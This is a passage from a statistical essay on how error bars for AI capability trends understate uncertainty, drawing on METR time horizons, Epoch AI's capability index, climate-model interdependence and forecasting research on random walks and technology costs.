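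$$\sigma^2\,\frac{n - V_{level} - V_{slope}}{n-2}.$$

With independent e's, both inflations are 1 and s² is correct on average. Under the developer assumption, the inflations are 4.5 and 0.63, s² averages 0.71σ², and the textbook standard error of the slope is about 6% too large. Under the fading assumption, the inflations are 4.3 and 2.4, s² averages 0.57σ², and the textbook standard error is about half the true one.

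Thirteen models have 78 pairwise correlations but only thirteen residuals, too few to estimate every correlation from the data. Cameron and Miller's guide shows that if an analyst uses the product of each pair's residuals as its covariance, the estimated variance is always zero, because least squares chooses the line that makes the weighted sum of the residuals zero. The analyst has to assume some structure first, for example that models from different developers are unrelated or that the correlation fades at a steady rate.

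### The effective number of climate models

Climate scientists faced a similar problem when they began to average the projections of a few dozen climate models, which simulate the atmosphere and oceans. *Climate model genealogy* (2013) reports that most of these models are closely based on earlier ones and that some exchange code with others. It argues that this interdependence largely goes unnoticed.

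Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, tried to count how many independent models there were. They took 24 models and compared each one's simulation of the climate from 1979 to 1999 with observations, for 35 quantities such as rainfall and surface temperature. This gave a map of errors for every model and quantity. They then calculated how strongly the maps of different models were correlated, and summarised the correlations with their eigenvalues λ:

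$$\frac{\left(\sum \lambda\right)^2}{\sum \lambda^2}.$$

Each eigenvalue measures how much of the variation lies along one independent pattern. If 24 models are unrelated, all 24 eigenvalues are 1 and the formula gives 24. If the models are identical, one eigenvalue is 24, the others are zero, and the formula gives 1.

By this measure the 24 climate models counted as about 7.5, and a second method gave about 9. Both figures are averages over the 35 quantities, and values for individual quantities ranged from about 3 to 15. Models from the same centre or with shared code were clearly similar, but removing six of them raised the effective number by less than 10%. Most of the reduction from 24 came from similarities among all the models.

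The eigenvalue formula gives a different answer from Kish's design effect even for simple clusters. The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of all the squared correlations, so for equal clusters the formula becomes n/[1 + (m − 1)r²]. Twenty models in clusters of four with r = 0.5 count as 11.4 independent models under this formula and 8 under Kish's. The formula also doesn't use release dates, so it gives the same number for five developers that release models side by side as for five that succeed one another, although the slope is much less certain in the second case. It is useful for describing how varied a group of models is, but it can't give the standard error of a trend.

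Annan and Hargreaves (2017), in *On the meaning of independence in climate science*, object that the theoretical basis for an effective number of climate models is unclear. Their example is climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. If the models amounted to eight independent estimates, each equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance that all eight erred in the same direction would be 1 in 128. The models' full range, 2.1 to 4.4 °C, would then be a 99% confidence interval for the true value. Annan and Hargreaves consider this much confidence unrealistic because all climate models share some limitations.

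Pennell and Reichler removed the error averaged across all the climate models before calculating their main results. When they left it in, the eigenvalue formula gave only three to four effective models. They could measure that shared error because they had observations of the actual climate. There is no comparable record of true AI capability, so an error common to all AI models would not appear in their residuals or in any correlation estimated from them. A constant error would shift the trend line without changing its slope, but an error that grew over time, for example because more benchmark questions leaked into training data each year, would make the line steeper.

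## What do published error bars on AI trends leave out?

Most published error bars on AI trends come from bootstrapping, which captures only the uncertainty from whatever is resampled. METR resamples the test tasks and keeps the models fixed, while some other researchers resample the models and keep the tasks fixed. Neither approach accounts for groups of models that beat or miss the trend together.

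### METR's three-level bootstrap

METR's current suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families. A family contains between one and 20 similar tasks, and each model usually attempts each task eight times. One round of the bootstrap has five steps:

1. Draw families at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original suite.
2. Draw tasks from each of those families in the same way.
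3. Draw runs from each of those tasks in the same way.
4. Refit each model's success curve to the redrawn results and read off its time horizon.
5. Fit a line to the logarithms of the horizons by release date and record the doubling time.

Kwa and colleagues ran 10,000 rounds on the original suite to get the 95% interval of 166 to 240 days around their 207-day doubling time.

The procedure starts with families because a model tends to pass or fail similar tasks together. A model that can write a script to convert one data file will probably manage the other conversion tasks in the same family. Drawing tasks one at a time would treat them as unrelated and make the interval too narrow. METR also weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts four times as much as a family with one task, instead of 16 times.

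The interval shows how much the doubling time might have differed if METR had drawn other tasks from the same pool. It doesn't cover luck in the models. If a developer's training run went unusually well, the resulting model is unusually strong in all 10,000 rounds, so this luck adds nothing to the width of the interval.

The list of record-setters also stays fixed when the tasks are redrawn, even though it depends on which tasks are used. On the original suite, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon 57% longer than the March version. On Time Horizon 1.1, its lead is only 3% (3.6 minutes against 3.5). In many redraws, the March version would be ahead, and the November version would not set a record but would still be in the fit.

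### Eight runs of one task

A model's repeated runs of the same task are also correlated. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 26 models and 228 tasks. Models either passed all their runs of a task or failed them all in 83% of model-task pairs, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent and had the success rates that the fitted curves predict.

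The excess arises because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. A model with a 50% success rate on one-hour tasks may pass half of them every time and fail the other half every time. Rerunning the same tasks then adds little information about the model's horizon, and only new tasks would help.

In one alternative fit, METR assumed a correlation of 0.1 between runs of the same task. Under Kish's design effect from the previous section, eight runs would then count as 4.7 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, they would count as only 1.8. Nguyen and Fithian estimate the correlation from the data, and their fit gives less weight to a task that a model has attempted many times.

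METR's interval already allows for this dependence. When the bootstrap draws a task, it includes that task's runs together, so a task that a model always passes counts as one piece of evidence. Drawing runs individually from one pool would make the interval too narrow.

### Why shared errors can cancel

In a post for METR, Thomas Kwa writes that the interval for a single model's time horizon has usually extended by a factor of about two in each direction. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, and Kwa says he has no idea whether the true horizon is 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours.

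Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope of the trend than in any one model's horizon. Tasks that take people equally long vary widely in how hard they are for AI, so a suite that happens to contain many tasks that are easy for AI raises every model's horizon.

Let c be the error that this draw of tasks adds to every model's log horizon, and let u_i be the additional error specific to model i. The measured value is then

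$$y_i = a + bt_i + e_i + c + u_i.$$

The slope is a weighted sum of these values, and its weights add up to zero:

$$\hat{b} = b + \sum_i w_i(e_i + u_i) + c\sum_i w_i = b + \sum_i w_i(e_i + u_i).$$

The shared error c does not affect the slope. It also cancels in the ratio of two models' horizons, which helps explain why Kwa considers comparisons between models slightly more precise than the horizons themselves.

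The benefit depends on how much of the error is shared. Across tasks, the success rates of two models have an average correlation of about 0.73, partly because every model does worse on longer tasks. The success curve already accounts for this effect. In an appendix, Kwa and colleagues compare each model's success on a task with what its curve predicts for a task of that length. The correlation between models' deviations from these predictions is lower, at 0.38.

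If the errors of any two models have correlation r, they contribute √(1 − r) times as much to the standard error of the slope as they would if they were uncorrelated. This reduces their contribution by about half when r = 0.73 and by about a fifth when r = 0.38, which is probably the better guide.

The long-run slope would be fairly certain even if none of the errors cancelled, because horizons have grown so much. They grew from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, which is 11.7 doublings. If GPT-2's true horizon were half its estimate and o3's were twice its estimate, growth would increase by two doublings, or 17%. The same errors matter more for recent years. In METR's Time Horizon 1.1, the horizon grew from 5 minutes for GPT-4o to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which is six doublings, so two more would increase growth by a third.

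Intervals are therefore most needed for recent trends, but METR's table comparing the two suites gives none for the 89-day doubling time since 2024. In the 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues said they had low confidence in their 2024–2025 trend because it included only seven frontier models.

### What happened when the tasks changed

METR's January 2026 revision of its task suite makes it possible to check whether the shared error is the same for every model. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. Its table of changes gives old and new estimates for seven models.

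| Model | Release | Old suite (minutes) | New suite (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March version | Mar 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November version | Nov 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

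The figures for both 2023 models fell, and those for all five 2025 models rose. If the new suite had been equally easier or harder for every model, all seven would have changed by roughly the same percentage. On the logarithmic scale, the seven changes average to a fall of only 4%, so the uniform part of the change was almost zero.

An error that grows with the release date does not cancel. Suppose the revision changes model i's log horizon by d(t_i − t̄), where t̄ is the average release date. The effect on the slope is

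$$\sum_i w_i\,d\,(t_i - \bar{t}) = d,$$

so the whole error passes into the slope. A line through the seven changes rises by 0.55 doublings a year. The fall in METR's doubling time since 2023, from 165 days to 131, is a rise from 2.2 doublings a year to 2.8. The tilt in these seven models is large enough to account for nearly all of that increase.

METR also changed its testing software, but this had little effect. On the new tasks, o3 has a horizon of 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new.

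Horizons can tilt in this way because each model's horizon is more sensitive to tasks of some lengths than others. Many short tasks are close to the limit of what GPT-4 can do, so replacing a few of them can move its horizon a lot. GPT-5's horizon depends more on tasks that take hours, and the revision raised the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31.

The same change can lower a strong model's horizon and raise a weak one's. METR recalculated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because removing its occasional failures on easy tasks made the success curve steeper. GPT-4's horizon is shorter than 15 minutes, so passing all those tasks would raise it.

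METR's bootstrap captures some of this tilt because each round changes the mix of short and long tasks, but only if each round uses the same redrawn tasks for every model. METR describes its current method as running the bootstrap independently for each model. That is fine for the interval around one model's horizon, but an interval for the slope calculated that way would treat the models' shared errors as unrelated.

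On the old suite, the 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 ran from 129 to 211 days, so the new estimate of 131 days barely falls inside it. METR points out that this interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the two suites overlap substantially. The new suite kept 155 of the 170 old tasks, some in revised form.

By a rough calculation, the slope changed by more than three times the standard error expected if tasks were independent draws from one pool. Under that assumption, the difference between the two slopes would have 0.39 times the variance of the old slope (1 + 170/228 − 2 × 155/228). The old interval implies a standard error of 0.28 doublings a year, so the difference would have a standard error of 0.17. The actual difference was 0.58, which is still more than twice its standard error if all 53 updated tasks count as new.

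This calculation ignores families and small differences in which models the two trends include. Still, it supports METR's view that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. METR had no rigid rule for choosing tasks, and resampling tasks within one suite can't show how the results would change if METR chose them differently.

### Errors that every round repeats

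Some shared errors are the same in every round of the bootstrap, so they shift the result without widening the interval. Until March 2026, METR's fit included a penalty that made the success curves too shallow. This tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, which made the trend too steep. Correcting the mistake reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Every bootstrap round used the same penalty, so the width of the interval did not reflect the error.

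The human time listed for each task also stays fixed. METR has human timings for only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and it estimates the rest. Its analysis suggests that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true time. The longest listed times probably include many overestimates, which would raise the strongest models' horizons. When METR capped all task lengths at eight hours, recent models' horizons fell by 10% to 15%, and older models' horizons changed less. In METR's post on the limits of its measure, Kwa credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with pointing out that timing errors on long tasks could distort estimates of how much progress sped up in 2025.

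A third source of shared error is the shape of the success curve. METR's fit assumes that tasks get steadily harder for AI as the logarithm of human time increases. Nguyen and Fithian allowed a more flexible relationship and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Their curve predicted held-out results better than a version of METR's fit that uses the same slope for every model. It also substantially changed the estimates for six models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, moving some outside METR's 95% intervals. This range includes the two versions of GPT-4 whose estimates fell so much in January 2026.

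Errors like these affect models of similar strength together. Such models tend to come out around the same time, so the errors can push several neighbouring models above or below the trend line, even if their developers have nothing in common.

### Redrawing the models

Kwa and colleagues also resampled the models. One of their figures shows how the projected date of a one-month time horizon varies under different kinds of uncertainty. The row labelled "Bootstrap (models)" shows the uncertainty from having a limited number of models. For other rows, they resampled the tasks or the runs, changed how the fit weights tasks, or multiplied the task times by random factors. Each row summarises 10,000 random changes to the data, with a box for the middle half of the dates and lines out to the 10th and 90th percentiles.

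This row covers chance in which models METR happened to measure, which the headline interval leaves out. For example, a round without o3 gives the trend METR would have found if it had never measured o3. The range of dates is wider when a few models strongly influence the trend line.

But drawing models one at a time ignores the ties between them. With Epoch AI's thirteen reasoning models, about 35% of bootstrap rounds would leave out o3-pro, the enhanced version of o3. Among the rounds that leave out o3, the share is 32%, so leaving out one model barely changes the chance of leaving out the other. In reality, a setback in developing o3 would probably have delayed or weakened both. The bootstrap would rarely show how the trend would change if a whole group of related models changed together, so some analysts redraw groups instead.

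Redrawing models can also change the period a trend covers. Only three of the 12 models in the 2025 paper came out before 2023, so about 3% of rounds would include none of them and measure only the recent trend.

A bootstrap that draws only from the final list of record-setters also fails to reapply the rule that selected them. If o1-mini had not existed, o1-preview would have taken its place in Epoch's fit, but a resample that omits o1-mini does not add o1-preview.

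In *The Customer Is the Builder*, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) study when organisations might build software with AI instead of buying it. They fit a line to METR's time horizons and resample the models to put intervals on milestone dates. The fit excludes models with horizons above 16 hours, which METR considers beyond its reliable range. The doubling time since 2023 is 129 days, and the line reaches a one-month horizon in September 2027.

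They resampled the models 10,000 times to get an interval for that date, and the 5th and 95th percentiles were April 2027 and February 2028. They note that this interval leaves out uncertainty from the choice of tasks. It also treats the starting year of the fit as fixed. If the fit starts in 2019, the line reaches the one-month horizon in November 2028, nine months after the interval ends.

Malo and colleagues also fitted a line only to frontier models released before the first coding agents appeared in February 2025. The eight models that followed all had longer horizons than the line predicted, by a median factor of 3.6. Resampling the earlier models would show how uncertain their trend was, but it could not predict that progress would speed up.

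*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) takes more account of relationships between models, though it studies how forecasting skill varies with capability rather than how capability changes over time. In one test, 28 models forecast what would happen in simulated worlds from a strategy game. At the longest range, models with higher ECI scores tended to make less accurate forecasts (rank correlation −0.42).

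There were about 330 questions at that range, giving some 9,240 combinations of model and question. The researchers calculated one average score per model rather than treating each combination as a separate observation. They then resampled the models 10,000 times while keeping the questions fixed, which gave a 95% interval from −0.72 to −0.02. They used the same method in their other tests, most of which included 26 to 29 models.

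Merrill and colleagues recognised that even 28 was too high a count. Two names in their list, mistral-large-2411 and mistral-large-latest, refer to the same model. Two versions of Grok 4 Fast differ only in a setting, and GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano are different sizes of one release. The researchers say such near-duplicates inflate the effective sample size, so they repeated the analysis in two ways.

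First, they recalculated the correlation seven times, leaving out one developer's models each time. It stayed negative, ranging from −0.35 without Google's models to −0.53 without DeepSeek's. Without OpenAI's ten models, it was −0.37 but no longer statistically significant, since only 18 models remained.

They then grouped the 28 models into 16 release lineages and kept one model from each. When they kept the most capable one, the correlation was −0.68, stronger than in the full set. Removing related models can therefore change an estimate as well as its uncertainty, because the original estimate counts every model from a large family separately.

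Merrill and colleagues also chose the representatives at random 10,000 times. The correlation was negative every time, and the middle 90% of values ran from −0.76 to −0.46. That range is narrower than the original bootstrap interval, but it reflects only the variation from the choice of representative. Every draw included all 16 lineages, so the range doesn't show how the result might change with a different set.

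The table below compares the methods in this section.

| Analysis | What the researchers redraw or leave out | What they hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, headline doubling time | Task families, tasks and runs | Models, human task times and the type of success curve |
| Kwa and colleagues, "Bootstrap (models)" | Single models | Tasks and runs |
| Malo and colleagues, milestone dates | Single models | Each model's measured horizon and the starting year |
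| Merrill and colleagues, main intervals | Single models | Questions |
| Merrill and colleagues, developer check | One developer at a time | Questions and all other developers' models |
| Merrill and colleagues, lineage check | The model representing each lineage | Questions and the 16 lineages |

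## Do deviations from the trend persist from one model to the next?

Resampling models one at a time makes the interval too narrow if models above the trend tend to follow others above the trend. The thirteen reasoning models in Epoch AI's fit show no such tendency, but tests on so few models would probably miss it. Over the longer period since GPT-4, the answer depends on whether the data include GPT-4.

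### Testing the residuals

All three of the usual tests for autocorrelation start with the residuals ê in order of release. The lag-one coefficient measures how closely each residual resembles the next:

$$r_1 = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \hat e_i\,\hat e_{i+1}}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat e_i^2}.$$

It is near zero if neighbouring residuals are unrelated, positive if they tend to have the same sign, and negative if they tend to alternate. The Durbin-Watson statistic uses the differences between neighbours instead:

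$$d = \frac{\sum_{i=2}^{n} (\hat e_i - \hat e_{i-1})^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat e_i^2}.$$

The Durbin–Watson statistic is roughly 2(1 − r₁), where r₁ is the correlation between successive residuals, so 2 means no autocorrelation and values well below 2 mean that deviations persist. A runs test ignores the size of the residuals and counts the unbroken stretches, or runs, above or below the line. With n₊ of the n residuals above and n₋ below, independent deviations would give 1 + 2n₊n₋/n runs on average, and persistent deviations give fewer.

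The table applies the tests to the ECI. The last two rows use the top scorer on each record-setting date in the July edition.

| Series | Lag-one coefficient | Durbin-Watson | Runs (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 reasoning models | 0.02 | 1.90 | 8 (7.5) |
| 17 record dates from GPT-4 on | 0.16 | 1.15 | 7 (9.2) |
| The same without GPT-4 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 4 (8.9) |

In the middle row, five consecutive models fall below the line and the next five lie above it, but no test is conclusive. The number of runs is only 1.2 standard deviations below its expected value. The Durbin-Watson statistic is 1.15, just inside the range of 1.13 to 1.38 that the standard tables treat as inconclusive for 17 observations at the 5% level. GPT-4 masks the pattern because it lies 8.6 points above the line, accounts for half the sum of squares in the denominator, and comes right before a model that is below the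 line. Without GPT-4, all three tests indicate autocorrelation, but the usual significance thresholds don't strictly apply when an analyst drops a point after looking at the data.

The lag-one coefficient of 0.02 for the thirteen reasoning models is also weak evidence. Its standard error is about 1/√n, or 0.28, and removing a trend biases it downward. For thirteen evenly spaced models, the coefficient averages −0.15 if deviations are independent and only about 0.2 if neighbouring deviations have a true correlation of 0.5. The observed value is midway between these averages, so it is consistent with both independence and a correlation of 0.5, which would cut the effective sample size for the slope by more than half.

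Uneven spacing between models makes the tests even less precise, because they count a gap of 16 days and a gap of 104 days as one step each. An analyst could instead group pairs of models by the number of days between them and average the products of their residuals within each group. With thirteen residuals, though, each group's average would depend on the same few large deviations.

### A shock that lasts

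Even a clear test result wouldn't show why the deviations persist. One possible reason is that a method spreads from one developer to the next, as reasoning training did. The deviations then stay positive until the method's advantage fades or the trend catches up.

When the trend line is fitted without GPT-4, the four record-setting models of early 2024 are still below it, the six from o1-mini to GPT-5 are above it, and the next five are below it again. o1 deviates the most, by 3.1 points. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro is also above the line, so the pattern isn't limited to OpenAI's models.

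Later models can fall back below the line even if the benefit of reasoning lasts. A straight line fitted across a permanent jump leaves the same sawtooth, because the jump makes the line steeper. This line rises by 15.7 points a year, compared with 10.3 for the four earlier models and 13.6 for the twelve reasoning models in this edition.

A forecast depends heavily on whether the jump was a single event. If it was, extending the 15.7-point slope assumes more jumps to come. If such jumps happen regularly in AI progress, a line fitted only to later models leaves them out.

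### A bend in the trend

Residuals also come in runs if progress speeds up but the analyst fits a straight line. The early and late models then lie above the line, and those in the middle lie below it. The analyst should change the shape of the trend in this case, because a wider interval would still be centred on the wrong path.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) is the most thorough test for such a bend. It compares eight curves on four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, in which models get five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. The table lists the curves from slowest to fastest implied growth.

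| Curve | Equation | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | a + bt | One constant rate |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | A jump and a new rate for reasoning models |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two joined at a break | A change of rate at a date chosen by the fit |
| Log-augmented linear | a + t(b + c ln t) | Slow acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
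| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p | Acceleration of adjustable strength |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Growth in proportion to the level above a |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Growth without limit by a finite date |

Epoch AI also chose the data points in four ways. The first used the usual list of record-setting models, and the second used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. The other two turned the records into daily series, either by carrying the best score forward until a new model beat it or by drawing a straight line from each record to the next. Interpolating keeps a faster pace of releases from looking like faster progress.

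To compare the curves, the researchers fitted each one to the early data, predicted the later scores, added one more observation and repeated the process. This expanding-window validation penalises a curve that fits the past closely but forecasts badly. The first windows ended in January 2024 for time horizons, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. The researchers measured errors for the next point and for all points within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. They had chosen the six-month horizon as the main test beforehand.

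Epoch AI then checked how much the ranking depended on particular data. It deleted one model at a time from the lists of releases, and contiguous blocks of 10% from the daily series, where deleting a single day would change almost nothing. A curve was included in the best-performing set if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these deletions. Epoch AI describes this as an approximate technique, not a formal test.

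Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration relative to a single line from 2023 onward, under all four ways of choosing models. Fitting separate trends to reasoning and non-reasoning models worked best across those three measures. Reasoning models had both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models. Several accelerating curves fit nearly as well on individual measures, so the exact growth rate remained uncertain.

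WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single line fitted it best. Developers may not have trained their models for its restricted conditions. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, too little to detect a modest acceleration. The three measures that did accelerate focus on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so developers can train models by trial and error at scale. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up.

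The winning curve also benefits from hindsight. A forecaster in June 2024 couldn't have drawn a separate line for reasoning models, because OpenAI had not yet released one. The split fits the past data better than the other curves do, but it doesn't help predict the next break.

The date of the bend is less certain than its existence. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, growth in the ECI rises by 90% from April 2024, while growth in METR's time horizon rises by 40% from October 2024. In a forum comment, Korenblit reports a Bayesian fit that puts METR's bend in early 2024, but says a bent line and a straight one fit almost equally well. The choice of trend shape affects forecasts more than it affects the fit. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a straight trend reaches a one-month horizon in September 2028 on average, and a quadratic trend reaches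 it ten months sooner.

### GPT-4's year in the lead

The rule that keeps only record-setters can create patterns in the residuals without any change in AI progress. Suppose the trend rises by one point a month and one model happens to score eight points above it. For the next eight months, models exactly on trend score below the record and are excluded, so only another unusually strong model could enter the data. The rule therefore favors models that score high by chance, and a single outlier leaves a long gap before the next entry.

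GPT-4 held the ECI record for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus beat it by 1.1 points. The list of record-setting models therefore omits any progress other developers made during that time. GPT-4 is also the earliest of the 17 data points, and the trend line rises by 13.4 ECI points a year with it and 15.7 without it.

GPT-4 has an even larger effect on the apparent acceleration. A line through the five record-setters before reasoning models rises by 2.7 points a year, and the later rate of 13.6 is about five times that. Leaving GPT-4 out raises the earlier rate to 10.3, which makes the later rate only about a third higher. The four remaining models were released within less than four months, so they are weak evidence for a slope, but the comparison shows how much the apparent acceleration can depend on one strong model at the start.

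The rule probably can't explain all of the acceleration in Epoch AI's study. The researchers extended the ECI back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5, so GPT-4 was no longer the first point. They also got the same overall result using a list of numbered releases that included models that never led.

But their daily series give GPT-4 more weight, because carrying the best score forward each day repeats GPT-4's result 352 times. A 10% block of the four-year ECI series covers about five months, so deleting one block removes less than half of those repeats.

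### A fixed line or a random walk

On the fixed line used so far, a lucky model does nothing for its successors, apart from any correlation that fades with time. In a random walk with drift, by contrast, each model starts from where the last one ended:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + \eta_t, \qquad \text{so} \qquad y_t = y_0 + \mu t + \sum_{i=1}^{t} \eta_i.$$

The drift μ is the average gain per step, and η is a shock that shifts every later score. AI models plausibly show both lasting and temporary deviations from the trend. Developers keep a good training method, dataset or base model and build on it, so those gains should last. A lucky draw of benchmark questions or a flaw in one model's final training need not affect the next model.

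The two assumptions lead to very different forecast errors. Suppose an analyst has n evenly spaced observations and forecasts h steps past the last one. Clements and Hendry (2000), in *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models*, give the error variance for a fixed line as approximately

$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{4}{n} + \frac{12h}{n^2} + \frac{12h^2}{n^3}\right),$$

and for a random walk as

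$$\omega^2\left(h + \frac{h^2}{n}\right).$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the deviations from the line, and ω is the standard deviation of the shocks. In the next table, σ and ω are both one point and n is 13.

| Steps ahead | Standard error, fixed line | Standard error, random walk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| 13 | 1.8 | 5.1 |

The random walk widens faster for two reasons. First, every future step adds a new permanent shock, which gives the term h. On a fixed line, only the deviation at the target date matters, and its variance is the same however far ahead the date is. Second, the slope is harder to estimate in a random walk. The best estimate of the drift is the last score minus the first, divided by the number of steps, so the scores in between don't improve it. The variance of this estimate is ω²/n, compared with 12σ²/n³ for the slope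 of a fixed line. With 13 observations and equal σ and ω, the random walk's variance is 14 times as large.

If the analyst knew the slope and level exactly, the fixed line's forecast error would not grow with the horizon. *The Effect of Parameter Uncertainty on Forecast Variances and Confidence Intervals* (Sampson, 1991) shows that when these values are estimated, the forecast variances of both the fixed line and the random walk eventually grow with the square of the horizon. The random walk still has the wider interval, but the shape of the widening no longer distinguishes the two models.

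Mistaking a random walk for a fixed line, or the reverse, can badly distort the reported uncertainty. Clements and Hendry simulated series of 100 periods with average growth of 2.5% a period and shocks of 5%. When they fitted a straight line to random walks, the textbook standard error of the growth rate averaged 0.04 percentage points, but the standard deviation of the estimates was 0.51, about twelve times as large. When they treated a fixed line as a random walk, the standard error was ten times too large. For 13 evenly spaced observations from a random walk, the textbook standard error of a fitted line's slope would be about a quarter of the true one.

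A random walk can even look like a bend in the trend. *Spurious Periodicity in Inappropriately Detrended Time Series* (Nelson and Kang, 1981) showed that fitting a line to a random walk leaves residuals that appear to move in cycles, typically 0.83 times as long as the sample. Over the three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5 Pro, such a cycle would last about two and a half years, long enough to put several consecutive models below the line and then several above it. *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression* showed that random walks with no drift still give an R² of about 0.44 when regressed on time, and that conventional tests often find a trend that doesn't exist. A standard correction for autocorrelation only partly solves the problem.

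Two trending series can also seem related when they are not. In *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, Granger and Newbold (1974) regressed one 50-step random walk on another that was unrelated to it. The usual 5% test gave a false positive in about three quarters of their 100 simulations, and in 96% when they used five unrelated explanatory series. When they regressed the step-by-step changes instead, the false positive rate fell to between 2% and 10%. They recommended analysing both levels and changes, and warned that in a smooth series of some twenty terms, one more term adds very little information. Ventosa-Santaulària (2009) reports that the problem also occurs in series with drift, fixed trends and broken trends. A plot of AI capability against training compute or research spending can mislead in the same way, because all three have risen together.

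Small samples rarely show which description is right. In further simulations, Clements and Hendry used a fixed line whose deviations had a correlation of 0.9 from one period to the next. With fewer than 50 observations, the random walk forecast better even though it was the wrong description. On actual data for British national income, a simple fixed line forecast worst up to 50 years ahead, while fixed trends did better beyond that. The forecast intervals were generally too narrow for the fixed line and too wide for the random walk. *Unit roots in the Nelson-Plosser data* (1996) compared the two on 14 annual American series and found that random-walk specifications regularly forecast better across sample sizes and horizons.

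### Evidence from 53 other technologies

Economists who study technology have dealt with short series by pooling many of them. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected cost histories for 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen, including transistors, solar modules, neoprene and milk. Many of the series had only 15 or 20 annual values, too few for a standard test of whether a single technology's costs follow a random walk.

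The researchers put themselves in every possible past year. They calculated the average change in log cost over the previous five years, extended it by 1 to 20 years and compared the forecast with what happened. This produced 6,391 forecasts. They divided each error by the recent volatility of that technology's costs, so that slow chemicals and fast computer chips could share one scale. For a random walk with independent shocks and m past changes, the average squared error h years ahead should be

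$$\frac{m-1}{m-3}\left(h + \frac{h^2}{m}\right).$$

The second factor is the random-walk formula above, and the first allows for having to estimate the volatility. At long horizons the actual errors grew at about the predicted rate, but they were roughly twice as large. Farmer and Lafond therefore let part of each year's shock carry over into the following year's change:

$$y_t - y_{t-1} = \mu + v_t + \theta v_{t-1}.$$

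With θ above zero, an unusually large fall in cost tends to precede another one. If the forecaster still uses the simple rule of extending the average change, the error variance becomes

$$\sigma_v^2\left[-2\theta + \left(1 + \frac{2(m-1)\theta}{m} + \theta^2\right)\left(h + \frac{h^2}{m}\right)\right].$$

A value of θ = 0.63 matched the observed errors best. It implies a correlation of 0.45 between one year's change and the next. That correlation nearly doubles the variance of a long-range forecast and makes its interval about 1.4 times as wide, compared with independent shocks of the same overall volatility.

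Many of the 6,391 forecasts used overlapping years of the same series, so they were heavily dependent on one another. To account for this, Farmer and Lafond simulated 10,000 datasets with the same lengths as the real ones, repeated all the forecasts on each, and checked how often the simulated errors deviated as far from the predicted distribution as the real errors did. With θ = 0.63, this happened in 16% to 21% of simulations, depending on how they measured the distance. The data were therefore compatible with that value, while the same test decisively rejected independent shocks.

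The value θ = 0.63 was chosen to match the size of the errors, so passing the test is weaker evidence for it than it sounds. Estimating θ separately for each technology and averaging gave only 0.25, which the test rejected (p-values from 0.1% to 1.1%). Estimates from short series are biased downward, which may explain part of the gap. Occasional breaks in the trend may explain some of the rest, because they enlarge forecast errors, as a higher θ would.

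For solar modules, whose price had fallen by about 10% a year, the method used 33 years of price changes and gave roughly a 5% chance that the price would be higher in 2030 than in 2013. Forecasting from a different variable would not necessarily have provided an independent check. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), forecasts based on cumulative production usually missed in the same direction as forecasts based on time, and by a similar amount.

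The value of 0.63 doesn't carry over directly to AI models. Many of the cost figures are yearly averages, and averaging creates positive correlation between successive changes even when the shocks are independent. Each model's capability score has its own measurement error, which lowers the correlation. If scores follow a fixed line with independent deviations, a score above the line makes the gain before it look too large and the gain after it too small, so successive changes have a correlation of −0.5. In a simple random walk, the correlation is zero.

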